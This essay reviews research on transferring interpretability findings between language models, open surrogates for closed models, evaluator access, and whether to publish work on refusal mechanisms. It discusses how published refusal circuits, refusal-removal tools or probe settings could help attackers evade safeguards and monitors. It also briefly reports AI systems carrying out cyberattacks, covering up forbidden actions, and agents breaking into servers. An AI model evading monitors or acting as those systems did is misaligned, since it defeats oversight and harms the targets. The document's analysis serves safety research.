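Some researchers expect transfer to become easier as models grow. According to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis (Huh et al., 2024), models trained in different ways develop increasingly similar internal representations because they learn about the same world. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) tested whether similar representations lead to similar reasoning by giving 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness to 16 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters.

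They measured similarity with centred kernel alignment,

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖),

where X and Y hold two models' activations, with one row for each problem and the average row subtracted, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is 1 when the two models arrange the problems in the same pattern. Rotating one model's activations makes no difference to it, so the original and rotated toy models would score 1 even though they need different steering vectors.

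Usama and Chang divided each model's layers into those before and those after a "decision point". The average CKA was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. They concluded that findings about how models process inputs should generalise across architectures, while findings about circuits for reasoning in late layers probably won't.

The measurements don't support a conclusion that strong. The decision point is the first layer at which a probe can predict better than chance whether the model will answer correctly, and a probe's success doesn't show that the model has decided anything there. Both figures also come from the last token of the prompt, before the model has generated any text, so the lower one does not measure differences in written reasoning. Another part of the paper gives a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274.

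The transformer architecture can also produce a score of about 0.875 without any learning. Untrained networks with random weights, used as a baseline, had an average CKA of 0.864, while the trained models scored 0.612 in the same comparison. The high score is therefore weak evidence that two models have learned to process inputs the same way.

Even perfectly similar representations can lead to different behaviour. Two toy models could compute the same pair of numbers for every request, but one refuses when the first number exceeds 2 and the other when it exceeds 5. Their CKA is 1, but only the first model refuses the bomb request, which ends at (3, 4) in both. Usama and Chang found a similar difference between the information a model contains and the information it uses. A probe trained on one model predicted with 66% accuracy whether another would answer correctly, compared with 62.9% for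 always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the part of the activations that such probes use changed only 1.5–5.5% of answers.

They also reported that the effect of removing a single attention head depends on architecture. Removing the most disruptive head changed 43–63% of answers in four models they classed as having multi-head attention, and 20% in two with grouped-query attention, where several heads share some of their computation. Architecture may well matter, but this comparison can't establish it. Each figure is the worst case among the heads tested, on only 30 problems, and the models differ in many other ways. The classification also seems to be wrong, because the two Qwen2.5 models in the multi-head group use grouped-query attention.

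One of the paper's main patterns was that models were more alike on questions most of them got wrong. This held for the science and truthfulness problems, but on school mathematics models were more alike on questions most got right, with a CKA of 0.89 against 0.76. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic allows few correct methods, so successful models end up with similar ones. They offered this explanation after seeing the result, but it fits the Pythia experiments, where the tasks were also simple enough to have few good solutions.

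### Experts and long reasoning

Many of the largest open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2, are mixtures of experts. In place of one MLP, a layer has many smaller ones, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token. The layer then adds

g₁E₁(h) + g₂E₂(h) + …

to the residual stream, where h is the incoming activation, the sum runs over the selected experts, E₁(h) is the output of one of them, and g₁ is the weight that the router gives it. The Pythia models have no router, so neither Trott nor Tigges and colleagues could find out how routing affects a circuit.

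Routing could make a mechanism depend on properties of the input that are unrelated to harm. Suppose the toy model has two experts. One adds half of the second number to the first, as the original MLP did, and the other adds nothing. If the router sends ordinary prose to the first expert and computer code to the second, a bomb request written as a comment in a program ends at (1, 4). The attention head has detected the harmful word, but the second expert leaves the first number unchanged, so the model complies.

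A small set of prompts can easily miss such a case. Patching also becomes harder to interpret, since changing an activation may cause the router to select different experts. A researcher can separate the direct effect of the changed activation from the effect of the different experts by repeating the experiment with the original selection held fixed.

Reasoning models may write thousands of tokens before answering, so a circuit that favours refusal at the end of the prompt may have little influence by the time the answer begins. Small errors in an explanation also accumulate. If an explanation predicts each important choice correctly 99% of the time, and the reasoning contains 200 such choices, the explanation will predict all of them correctly only about 13% of the time, assuming independent errors.

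Some findings do extend to these models. The separation between recognising harm and refusing appeared in a multilingual mixture-of-experts model, as described earlier. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that reinforcement learning can produce emergent misalignment in reasoning models. Both are general patterns, and neither shows that a particular circuit found in a small dense model also exists in a model with a different architecture.

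### What carries over, and how reliably

Methods have the strongest record of carrying over from small models to larger ones. Researchers have obtained causal results with patching on a 70-billion-parameter model and with sparse autoencoders on GPT-4o. They usually have to refit the tools for each model, and a tool that works on one model may be less informative on another. If automated analysis becomes cheap and reliable, transferring anything other than methods may matter less, because people could analyse every open model directly. Trott replies that they would still need a theory of which models are alike to make sense of the results.

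Moderate evidence suggests that kinds of mechanism transfer from small models to larger ones, at least for simple operations that nearly every language model needs. Heads that attend to the previous token, induction heads and name movers all recur across sizes. Persona features, which belong to a more complicated area, are also promising candidates for transfer. The evidence on refusal is less consistent. Chu and colleagues found a clear route from detection heads to refusal heads in five of their six models, but hardly any in Llama 3, and all six were small. The geometry of refusal also depends partly on how developers word their training examples, and that wording can differ even between models of the same size.

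Specific circuits transfer poorly. Individual attention heads change function during a single training run, and Yu and colleagues found refusal circuits in the same weights that shared less than half of their neurons. A list of important heads or neurons from a small model therefore gives almost no information about which components matter in a large one. Barez and colleagues similarly warn that even a complete explanation of one model may not apply to others if models share only general algorithms.

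### Predicting the larger model before looking

A researcher who believes that a mechanism carries over to a larger open model should write down what she expects to find before she examines it, because a larger model has more components that could match by chance. If one attention head in a thousand passes a test for a "detection head" by chance, a model with 144 heads will usually contain no false match, while one with 5,120 heads will contain about five. The prediction that the larger model has detection heads is therefore too weak.

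A better prediction about the refusal circuit of Chu and colleagues would give numbers. A researcher might predict that exchanging the detection heads' outputs between harmful and harmless prompts will close at least 15% of the gap in refusal-head activity, that exchanging the outputs of the same number of random heads will close less than 5%, and that the model will refuse less often on prompts she has not yet used. She should also say which similarities between the two models she is claiming. If she expects the heads to be at a similar relative depth, finding them elsewhere counts against that claim but not against the claim that they serve the same function.

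She then tests the prediction on several sizes within one family, which keeps the architecture and much of the training similar, and on several families at about the same size. Using only one family can be misleading. For instance, the reported growth of evaluation awareness with model size did not hold in the Qwen models. If she wants to draw conclusions about mixture-of-experts models or models that reason at length, she should include at least one of that kind.

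A prediction about another model can fail for several reasons. The model may lack the behaviour, as the smaller Chinchilla did. It may have the behaviour but produce it in a different way, and this failure matters most for a claim about transfer. Or the mechanism may be present but the experiment missed it, perhaps because a backup component took over when the main one was removed. Researchers can check for this by removing several candidate components together, or by planting a known mechanism in the model and testing whether their method detects it.

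Even if the prediction succeeds in all five families, the calculation used earlier for refusals only gives an upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or about 45%, on the share of families in which it fails. That limit assumes the five families are a random sample of the models she cares about. As Trott points out, research and commercial interests determine which models exist, so they aren't a representative sample.

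Researchers need to publish failed attempts to find a small model's mechanism in larger ones, because otherwise the literature will overstate how often findings carry over. Suppose ten teams each look for a mechanism in a different large model, and three find it. If only those three publish, the literature will contain three confirmations and no exceptions.

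## Using an open model to explain a closed one

If the larger model is closed, outsiders cannot look for the predicted components and have to argue from an open surrogate. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) measured how far such arguments can be trusted. The researchers, who work at Meta, used the probabilities of the most likely next tokens, which some providers return along with the text.

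### Measuring agreement from probabilities

The method needs a task with fixed answers, such as "true" and "false". Let z be the model's final activation at the end of the prompt, just before it writes its first token. If u_t is the vector of token t in the model's last layer, then

log P(t) = z · u_t − C,

where z · u_t means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products, and C depends on every token in the vocabulary. An outsider can't work out C from a handful of probabilities, but it is the same for both answers, so subtraction removes it:

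ℓ = log P(true) − log P(false) = z · (u_true − u_false) = z · v.

Here ℓ is the log-odds and v is the readout direction. If a provider reports a probability of 0.8 for "true" and 0.1 for "false", the log-odds are log 8, or about 2.1. This gives the outsider the product of z and v without seeing either.

To find out what the answer depends on, she removes part of the prompt and measures the log-odds again. The attribution of that part is

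Δℓ = ℓ(whole prompt) − ℓ(prompt without the part) = Δz · v,

where Δz is the difference between the two final activations.

Suppose two models both have v = (1, 0.5) and z = (2, 1), so their log-odds, v·z, are both 2.5. An analyst removes the same sentence from both prompts. In the first model, Δz is (1, −0.5), so the attribution, v·Δz, is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. In the second, Δz is (0.5, −1), so the attribution is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. Removing the sentence changes z by the same amount in both models, a length of about 1.12, but it changes the log-odds only in the first.

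Chlenski and colleagues define four kinds of surrogate fidelity, which differ in what they compare.

| Measure | What it compares | Access needed to the closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction fidelity | The two models' log-odds on each prompt | Probabilities |
| Attribution fidelity | The two models' attributions for each removed part | Probabilities |
| Mechanistic fidelity | Internal quantities, such as the length of Δz, its alignment with v, or attention | Internals |
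| Cross-level fidelity | The surrogate's internal quantities and the closed model's attributions | Probabilities |

For two-answer tasks, each measure is an r², the square of the correlation between two sets of numbers. It is 0 when they have no linear relationship and 1 when one set predicts the other exactly after rescaling and shifting. Because shifting is allowed, r² can be 1 even when two models give opposite answers every time. This happens, for example, if one model's log-odds on three prompts are 1, 2 and 3 and the other's are −3, −2 and −1. Reports of prediction fidelity should therefore also include how often the answers match.

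### Agreement among eleven models

The study covered eleven models from four families. The researchers ran five open models themselves: Llama 3.1-8B and four sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They accessed the other six through APIs: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and three larger Llama models. The weights of these three Llama models are public, but the researchers treated them as closed, mainly because they lacked the hardware to run them. Half of the 30 "open-to-closed" pairs therefore have an open-weight model as the target.

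Most of the analysis uses BoolQ, a set of 3,270 passages, each with a true-or-false question. Chlenski and colleagues removed one sentence at a time, including sentences of the instructions and the question itself, which gave 27,516 removals. Over all pairs, median prediction fidelity was 0.718 and median attribution fidelity was 0.451. Over the open-to-closed pairs alone, these medians were 0.669 and 0.404.

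When the researchers removed single words instead of sentences, median attribution fidelity fell to 0.168. It fell about as much between open models, which give identical results on every run, so noise in the hosted services does not explain the drop. On WinoGrande, a test of choosing which of two options fits a blank in a sentence, even prediction fidelity was only 0.224.

To judge whether 0.451 is low, the researchers estimated the r² expected from chance and from perfect agreement. For chance, they shuffled one model's attributions among sentences with the same role and position in prompts where both models had given the same pair of answers. This gave an r² of 0.175, mainly because removing the question makes every model less likely to give its original answer. For the passage's sentences alone, r² was 0.017 in the shuffled data and 0.404 in the real data, so the models agree substantially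 about content. Repeated runs of the same models gave an upper limit of at least 0.913. Most of the gap between 0.451 and 1 therefore reflects real differences between models.

The researchers could also compare the internals of the five open models. The share of attention that each sentence received was strongly correlated between models (median r² of 0.904), but one model's attention explained only about 0.2% of the variation in another's attributions. A surrogate's attention pattern may therefore closely match that of other models and still give almost no information about which sentences push their answers towards "true" or "false".

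Attention is never negative, so it could not have matched the direction of an effect. When Chlenski and colleagues ignored direction, average attention explained about 20% of the variation in the size of the attributions, or 12–14% for passage sentences. For passage sentences, the length of Δz in an open model explained 42.5% of the variation in the size of another model's attributions. Some internal measurements therefore provide information about other models, though attention provides little.

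Between open models, r² was 0.843 for the length of Δz and 0.201 for its alignment with v. This seems to fit the pattern in the example with v = (1, 0.5), though much of the agreement on length came from the instructions. Removing an instruction changes every model's final activation a great deal and its answer very little. For passage sentences, r² was 0.599 for length and 0.137 for alignment. The same models' attributions agreed better than their alignments did, at 0.394, so two models can rely on the same sentences even when they agree poorly on alignment.

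### Holding the correct answer fixed

The abstract of *Surrogate Fidelity* states that models giving the same answer often do so for different reasons. The difference between 0.718 and 0.451 supports this less than it appears to, because the easy task of telling true statements from false ones raises prediction fidelity. Suppose one model's log-odds on four true statements are 4, 4, 6 and 6, and another's are 4, 6, 4 and 6. The correlation is zero, so neither model's confidence predicts the other's. Adding four false statements with the same numbers made negative raises r² to about 0.92, only because both models distinguish true from false.

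Attributions are differences, so this constant gap between true and false statements cancels out. To make the comparison fairer, Chlenski and colleagues recalculated both measures on prompts with the same correct answer.

| BoolQ prompts | Prediction fidelity | Attribution fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
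| Correct answer "true", both models right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| Correct answer "false", both models right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

With the correct answer fixed, the gap narrows for true statements and disappears for false ones. When both models are also right, it reverses. The last two rows need some caution because keeping only correct answers narrows the range of log-odds, which tends to lower a correlation. Even so, the table shows that models do not always agree more on answers than on reasons. The attribution figure itself is far below its upper limit in every row, which is the evidence that their reasons often differ.

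Prediction fidelity is still useful for choosing a surrogate, because it ranked the 55 pairs in almost the same order as attribution fidelity did (rank correlation 0.94). Choosing a surrogate from the same family helped only a little. The median attribution fidelity was 0.489 within families and 0.439 between them, and the smallest Qwen was a poor surrogate for every other model, including the larger Qwens.

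### When Qwen explains GPT-4o

An average over thousands of prompts can hide a group of prompts on which the surrogate works well. Chlenski and colleagues looked for such a group using Qwen 2.5-14B as a surrogate for GPT-4o. For each prompt, they calculated how much Qwen's answer depended on a single sentence of the passage. If Qwen answered "true" and removing each of a passage's three sentences in turn lowered its log-odds by 3, 0.2 and −0.1, its support on that prompt would be 3, the largest of the three. This calculation doesn't involve GPT-4o, so a researcher could do it before sending GPT-4o any prompts.

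Qwen and GPT-4o had the same most influential sentence on 82% of high-support prompts (the top third by support) and 47% of the rest. On the high-support prompts, guessing would have identified GPT-4o's sentence 29% of the time, and picking the sentence that shared the most words with the question would have done so 63% of the time. Much of the 82% therefore requires no access to any model's internals, though using Qwen is a clear improvement. All six hosted models showed a similar gap, with 76–86% agreement on high-support prompts and 43–53% on the rest. The gap also appeared when Llama 3.1-8B was the surrogate.

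Qwen's confidence did not predict agreement with the hosted models as support did. Qwen matched their top sentence no more often on the third of prompts where its log-odds were most extreme than on the others. A model can have high confidence in an answer that doesn't rest on any one sentence, for example when a statement is false because the passage never mentions it. For the same reason, the result for support applies mainly to "true" answers. Qwen answered "true" on between 82% and 86% of the high-support prompts, and high support made much less difference among its "false" answers.

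The most important limit for safety is that Qwen matched a hosted model's top sentence less often when it did not share the model's mistake. Their top sentences matched on 66–80% of the high-support prompts when both gave the same wrong answer, but on only 40–49% when the hosted model was wrong and Qwen was right, which is no better than on low-support prompts. People usually want an explanation of a closed model because it did something unexpected, and a surrogate that behaves properly in the same situation is unlikely to provide one.

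### Beyond true-or-false questions

The study tested tasks with two to four fixed answers, scored at the first token. It did not test free text, refusals or agents, where the important behaviour can span thousands of tokens and many tool calls. Removing sentences can't establish that two models share a circuit, and the researchers left activation patching, steering vectors and sparse-autoencoder features to future work. Given earlier evidence that circuits vary between open models, there is little reason to expect closed models to match them more closely.

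The study left out Claude and the GPT-5 family because they provide no probabilities. Providers that do return probabilities return them only for the most likely tokens, so a very improbable answer may be missing. For GPT-4.1, this removed about a quarter of the BoolQ comparisons, mostly those on which the model was most certain. The closed models in the study are also old by now. In December 2026, thezvi's *AI #197* named GPT 6.2 Astra as the latest frontier model.

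Outsiders also don't know what system prompt a closed product uses. Chlenski and colleagues replaced the system prompt on 400 logic questions and compared how the models' log-odds changed. Across ten alternative prompts, the average r² between models' changes was only 0.092. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had a prediction fidelity of about 0.84, but the new prompts shifted their answers in almost unrelated ways. A good match between two models under one system prompt may therefore be weak evidence of how they respond to another.

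### Judging a surrogate claim

Suppose a researcher finds that an open model's refusals depend on attention heads that respond to harmful words, and claims that a closed model refuses for the same reason. She should specify whether she means that the closed model refuses the same requests, that its refusals depend on the same words, or that it contains heads that do the same job. If both models refuse the same requests, that supports only the first claim. To test the second, she would need to change the wording of the requests.

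She then has to measure attribution for refusals, since a result on BoolQ doesn't carry over. If the provider gives no probabilities, she can estimate them by repetition. Suppose the closed model refuses a request in 90 of 100 runs, and in 60 of 100 after she removes a sentence. The attribution of that sentence is

log(90/10) − log(60/40) ≈ 2.20 − 0.41 = 1.79,

with a 95% interval of roughly 1.0 to 2.6. This is slow work. For 200 requests of ten sentences each, she would need 220,000 runs. It also fails on requests that the model refuses every time, because the log-odds are then infinite. She can use borderline requests instead, but her conclusion will apply only to those.

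She can interpret the agreement by comparing it with a few baselines. Shuffling the attributions gives the level of agreement due to chance, and running the closed model twice gives the highest agreement she could expect. Comparing the surrogate with a simple rule, such as picking the sentence with the most alarming words, shows how much the surrogate adds. She should measure agreement separately for requests that both models refuse, requests that both answer, and requests on which they differ, so that obvious cases don't inflate the result. The surrogate is most likely to mislead her on requests where the models differ.

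To test the claim about heads, a researcher needs a prediction that follows from the open model's internals and not from common sense. She could find two equally rare synonyms for a harmful word, only one of which activates the heads, and predict that the closed model will refuse more often when a request contains the activating word. A failed prediction would be evidence against the claim. Success would give the claim some support, but a model with a different mechanism might respond to the same words, so experiments on text alone can't settle which components produce a refusal.

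An analyst should date the result and repeat the analysis after model updates. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite gave identical outputs in five repeated runs, but its attributions correlated at only 0.925 with those from a run about two months earlier, apparently because Google had changed the hosted model. GPT-4o's attributions correlated at 0.891 with those from its own earlier run.

### Developers' analyses of their own models

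A developer can study its own closed model directly, without using an open one as a surrogate. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic describes as its lightweight production model. Later that year, in *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues studied how a harmful framing affects the same model's answers to multiple-choice questions. Its accuracy on 129 questions fell from 100% to 48.1%, and steering one refusal feature recovered most of the loss. An outsider could have measured the fall, but only someone with access to the model's internals could test whether refusal caused it. Anthropic's team asks readers to treat such updates as preliminary.

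Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that Anthropic's interpretability team had mainly pursued a full understanding of neural networks but now gives more weight to research likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. The team therefore wants to monitor activations directly.

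The other main reason is a series of incidents in which Claude and other systems carried out cyberattacks on real targets or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what a model was representing when it acted and which parts of the context influenced it.

Both developments also make open models less useful as surrogates for closed ones. As models write down less of their reasoning, comparing their text reveals less about what a closed model does. An incident involves one model in one situation, so studying an open model that would have behaved differently in that situation can't show what went wrong. Analysing Qwen could not explain mistakes it didn't share for the same reason.

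Outsiders cannot check developers' analyses of their own closed models. A company chooses which investigations to run and which to publish, and it has an interest in the results. Releasing the tools helps a little. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the J++ lens, an improved version of the Jacobian Lens that discards groups of activations that produce poor readings. They released the code, ready-made lenses and a demonstration on Qwen3.6-27B, so outsiders can now test whether the method works, though only on an open model.

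### Access for outside evaluators

A third option is to let outsiders into the company. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November 2026. Goodfire, the interpretability company, will place researchers at OpenAI to analyse model internals in order to monitor and debug training runs. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and Transluce will assess the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

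Depending on the assessment, the evaluators may see model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems. This is far more access than any API offers, but the terms restrict what the public will learn. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but Goodfire plans to publish some of them.

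Critics object that evaluators do not have the same access as employees, which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. The pilots are short (six people for four months in Apollo's case, six weeks in Transluce's), and the evaluators cannot read the company's internal messages or talk to whomever they like. None of the four is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed argue that the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide what it wants. thezvi considers the work worthwhile but agrees that it falls well short of the promise.

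Dario Amodei wants the law to require more. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that his proposal includes independent testing, embedded evaluators with employee-like access, and regulators who could block a model's release or internal use. Under such a law, companies would no longer decide whether to admit evaluators, but the law would still have to specify what evaluators may publish.

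An evaluator with limited access to a closed model could establish whether an open model is a good guide to a particular mechanism in it. She could take a published experiment on the open model, such as exchanging the detection heads' outputs between harmful and harmless prompts, find the corresponding heads in the closed model, and run the experiment there. She would need to publish only the method, the model version and the share of the gap that the exchange closed, so the developer could keep its weights secret.

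## Deciding what to publish about safety mechanisms

Researchers who study open models usually publish far more than an evaluator inside a company could. They often report which components produce refusals and how they found them, and release the code to repeat the work. The same details could help someone who wants a model to stop refusing.

Barez and colleagues describe several ways this could happen. An attacker who reads an account of the circuit behind refusals may learn what kinds of request would fail to activate it. If a company monitors its model using certain sparse-autoencoder features, an attacker who knows which ones can look for inputs that leave them inactive. A method for correcting facts stored in a model can also insert false ones. Barez and colleagues class this risk as current, although their examples describe possible attacks, not ones that have happened.

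Mistakes are hard to undo. A developer can ask hosting sites to stop offering a model, but existing copies keep working and people can pass them on directly, as Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. A repaired version helps only the people who install it, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026).

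Open-source software has a similar problem with updates, but the owners of a web server have good reason to install a security fix, because the flaw mostly endangers them and their users. When someone finds a way to defeat a model's refusals, people who want the refusals gone will keep the old copy instead of installing the fix. The fix still protects businesses that use the model in good faith.

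### What secrecy can protect

The usual reply is that anyone with the weights can already defeat refusals in other ways. The thousands of "abliterated" models listed on Hugging Face support this. Peter Garraghan, the founder of Mindgard, told CBS News that every open-weight model has such a version. His claim is sweeping, and he sells AI security, but withholding a paper would hardly make an unrestricted copy of a popular model harder to get.

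Secrecy helps more when attackers can't examine the safeguard themselves. Suppose a company runs an open model on its own servers and uses a probe to flag harmful requests. Outsiders can't see the probe's readings, and they may lose an account each time they fail to evade it. If the company published the probe's exact settings, outsiders could practise evading it on their own copy of the model. The details of a live monitor are therefore a better candidate for secrecy than those of the model's built-in refusal mechanism, which anyone with the weights can study. They also need to stay secret only until the company trains a new probe, whereas nobody can replace the refusal mechanism in copies that people have already downloaded.

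*Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (Hobbhahn and Chan, 2023) warns that developers may start training their models against published tests for deception. A model could then pass the tests and still deceive people in ways that the tests don't cover. The paper recommends keeping some tests in reserve.

Opponents of secrecy argue that outside scrutiny finds faults and produces defences. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a July industry letter, concedes that developers lose control of released weights. But it argues that openness helps people develop safeguards, and cites open-source software as a precedent. More than 200 organisations eventually signed it. Many of them build products around open models, though Google and OpenAI, which offer mostly closed ones, joined within days, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026).

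The letter cites no studies for its claim about safeguards, but one incident partly supports it. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate because the guardrails on advanced closed models had misclassified its reverse engineering as an attack. This shows that defenders can need capable models without strict guardrails, but not that publishing research on refusal leads to better guardrails. Chu and colleagues provide better evidence for that, since they used their account of refusal to strengthen models against attack. So does the work on networks trained on group operations, where a third team could correct two earlier explanations because both were public.

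In its reply to the letter, Anthropic says it has never sought a ban on open weights and regards open models without dangerous capabilities as a public good. Amodei, who wrote the reply, thinks it is very difficult to apply guardrails to open models or monitor their use. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and thinks the tests should determine whether openness adds risk. Tests could answer part of that question by measuring, before release, how easily people can remove a model's refusals, but they can't measure how many defences researchers will later develop by studying the model.

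### Marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues argue that analyses of open models should estimate marginal risk, the risk that a model adds beyond what closed models or existing technology, such as web search, already create. The same idea applies to a publication:

marginal harm = expected harm with the publication − expected harm without it.

Suppose 1,000 people want an unrestricted copy of a model for harmful purposes. If 950 would get one without a new tool for removing refusals, and 970 would with it, the tool enables only 20 more people, even if all 970 use it. If the model is new, and only 30 could get a copy without the tool but 600 could with it, the tool enables 570 more. If somebody else would have published an equivalent tool three months later, most of that effect lasts only three months.

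The framework has six steps. The analyst specifies who might misuse the technology and how, describes the existing risk, describes the existing defences, looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, considers how easily defences could adapt, and states her assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. Those six may still be right about the danger, but they don't establish that open models increased it.

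Kapoor and colleagues worked through two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities, because attackers already had tools for this, defenders could use the same models, and the researchers knew of no successful malicious use of open models for it. They judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images made without the subject's consent, because people could adapt open image models to depict a particular person and share the adapted models with non-experts, and some of these models ran on a phone.

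Such verdicts can go out of date. The first one assumed that the balance between attackers and defenders would not change dramatically as models improved. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model, found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities and wrote working exploits without human guidance. An open model with that ability would need a new assessment. This may be needed soon, as Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* estimates that the best open models are about six months behind the best closed ones.

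The baseline for marginal risk also changes with each publication, because a tool that is already public counts as existing technology when the next author assesses theirs. If ten publications each raise the risk by 5% over the last, each author can truthfully call the increase small, but the total increase is 63%. Tse and colleagues warn of this effect in successive model releases and recommend periodic reviews of the total risk. As Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge, the framework also does not weigh risks against benefits, so authors have to do that separately.

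### A general account and a ready-made tool

Two examples of publications about refusal in open models are a report that MLPs contribute more to refusal than attention does in several small models, and a program that takes a model and produces a copy that no longer refuses.

| | General account | Ready-made tool |
|---|---|---|
| Added capability | Little, since the reader still needs a working method | Little if unrestricted copies already exist, but possibly a lot for new or better-protected models |
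| Skill required | Enough to design and run experiments | Enough to run a program |
| Defensive benefit | Suggests what developers should strengthen and test | Lets developers measure how well their safeguards resist removal |
| Possibility of repair | Developers can use the finding in later models | Later models may resist the tool, but existing copies stay vulnerable |
| Reach to closed models | Suggests hypotheses that outsiders can test only through text | None without access to the weights |

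Tse and colleagues divide potential misusers into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to an AI developer's. Ordinary users don't need the skill to modify a model if a more capable group does it and shares the result, so the most important factor is how many groups are able and willing to do that.

Suppose 20 groups could remove a new model's refusals, and each has a 10% chance of doing so and sharing the copy within a month. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Publishing a tool that doubles each group's chance raises the total only to about 99%. If the model's safeguards are so strong that only two groups could remove them, the total is 19%, and publishing a tool that gives 18 more groups the same 10% chance raises it to 88%. Publication is therefore more worrying in the second case, which will become more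 common if developers learn to build safeguards that are harder to remove.

The harm an unrestricted copy can do depends on the model. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the gap in dangerous capabilities between a model with safeguards and the same model without them widens as models grow. A tool that caused little harm when it was published could therefore become more dangerous without any change to its code. But the largest open models need expensive hardware, which keeps most users from running them at home, and removing refusals can't give a model knowledge it never learned.

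Developers have a legitimate use for such tools. Ordinary tests give only a lower bound on the worst a model can do, so Tse and colleagues recommend that developers attack their own safeguards before release. This doesn't require publishing the tool, because its author could share it privately with developers and evaluators, although small developers and independent researchers may then not get access. Sharing the general account only privately would sacrifice more, since its main value lies in letting other researchers check it and build on it, and publishing it adds little risk.

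### Do usefulness and hazard rise together?

If a refusal mechanism found in one open model also exists in others, developers and attackers can both reuse their defences and attacks across those models. The most useful findings might therefore also be the most dangerous to publish.

Hobbhahn and Chan made a similar argument about a different hazard. They worried mainly that interpretability would help people build more powerful AI before anyone could make it safe, and thought this danger was probably proportional to how useful the research was for safety. A commenter on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* went further and doubted that many deep insights could help people align a network without also helping them improve it.

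The historical evidence is mixed. Hobbhahn and Chan found that two papers on improving models cited research on induction heads as a core motivation. A later commenter on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* knew of no advance of this kind that had lasted in the leading models. But *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* credits sustained study of attention mechanisms with numerous fundamental improvements. Understanding a network can evidently help people improve it, but these examples are too few and too loosely described to show that the two effects are proportional.

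Publishing findings about a safeguard seems unlikely to help attackers and defenders equally. A defender has to account for every route to a harmful answer, because an attacker needs only one that works. An attacker may be able to switch off a model's refusals using a single direction in its activations, without understanding how the model refuses, so an incomplete finding can help attackers more than defenders.

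The harm a publication can do is also limited by the number of people who can't already get an unrestricted copy of the model. In the earlier example, 950 of 1,000 people already could, so no publication could enable more than 50 others. For many current open models, the number remaining is probably small, so better explanations of their refusals could help developers design the next model's safeguards without adding much danger. This doesn't apply to safeguards that nobody yet knows how to remove.

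When attack methods transfer better between models, the risk increases mainly for new open models. An attacker whose method works on a new release doesn't need to start again, and the developer may have less time to respond. Closed models are less exposed because an attacker without the weights can't intervene on the activations. The attacker can only use an open model to predict which requests a closed one will answer, and those predictions are imperfect. If they improve, both outside auditors and attackers will benefit.

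The risk of publishing also depends on the type of finding. Hobbhahn and Chan rate detection methods such as probes as less risky than foundational insights, because such methods rarely lead to new architectures or training methods. They see very little risk in a paper that merely finds another circuit. This ranking can change when the concern is attacks on safeguards. A foundational insight about superposition might be no use to an attacker, while the exact settings of a deployed probe could help an attacker avoid detection.

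### What researchers advise and do

Hobbhahn and Chan recommend "differential publishing", in which researchers first share risky work with a few trusted people and publish low-risk work widely. Between these extremes, they can choose a specialist forum, a preprint or a conference, each of which reaches more readers who don't work on safety.

The researchers they consulted disagreed about how much caution was needed. One favoured publishing almost all interpretability work. Another wanted stronger norms of secrecy before anyone made a crucial discovery. Stephen Casper and Neel Nanda both thought the choice of project mattered more, since work that is too dangerous to publish is often not worth doing. Choosing projects carefully avoids some hard decisions, but researchers can't always predict what they will find.

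Secrecy may hinder work on tools more than work on theories. Another commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post quoted an argument that software improves because thousands of people use it, complain about it and make small changes. On this view, a library kept within a trusted circle would improve slowly, even if everyone in the circle were an expert.

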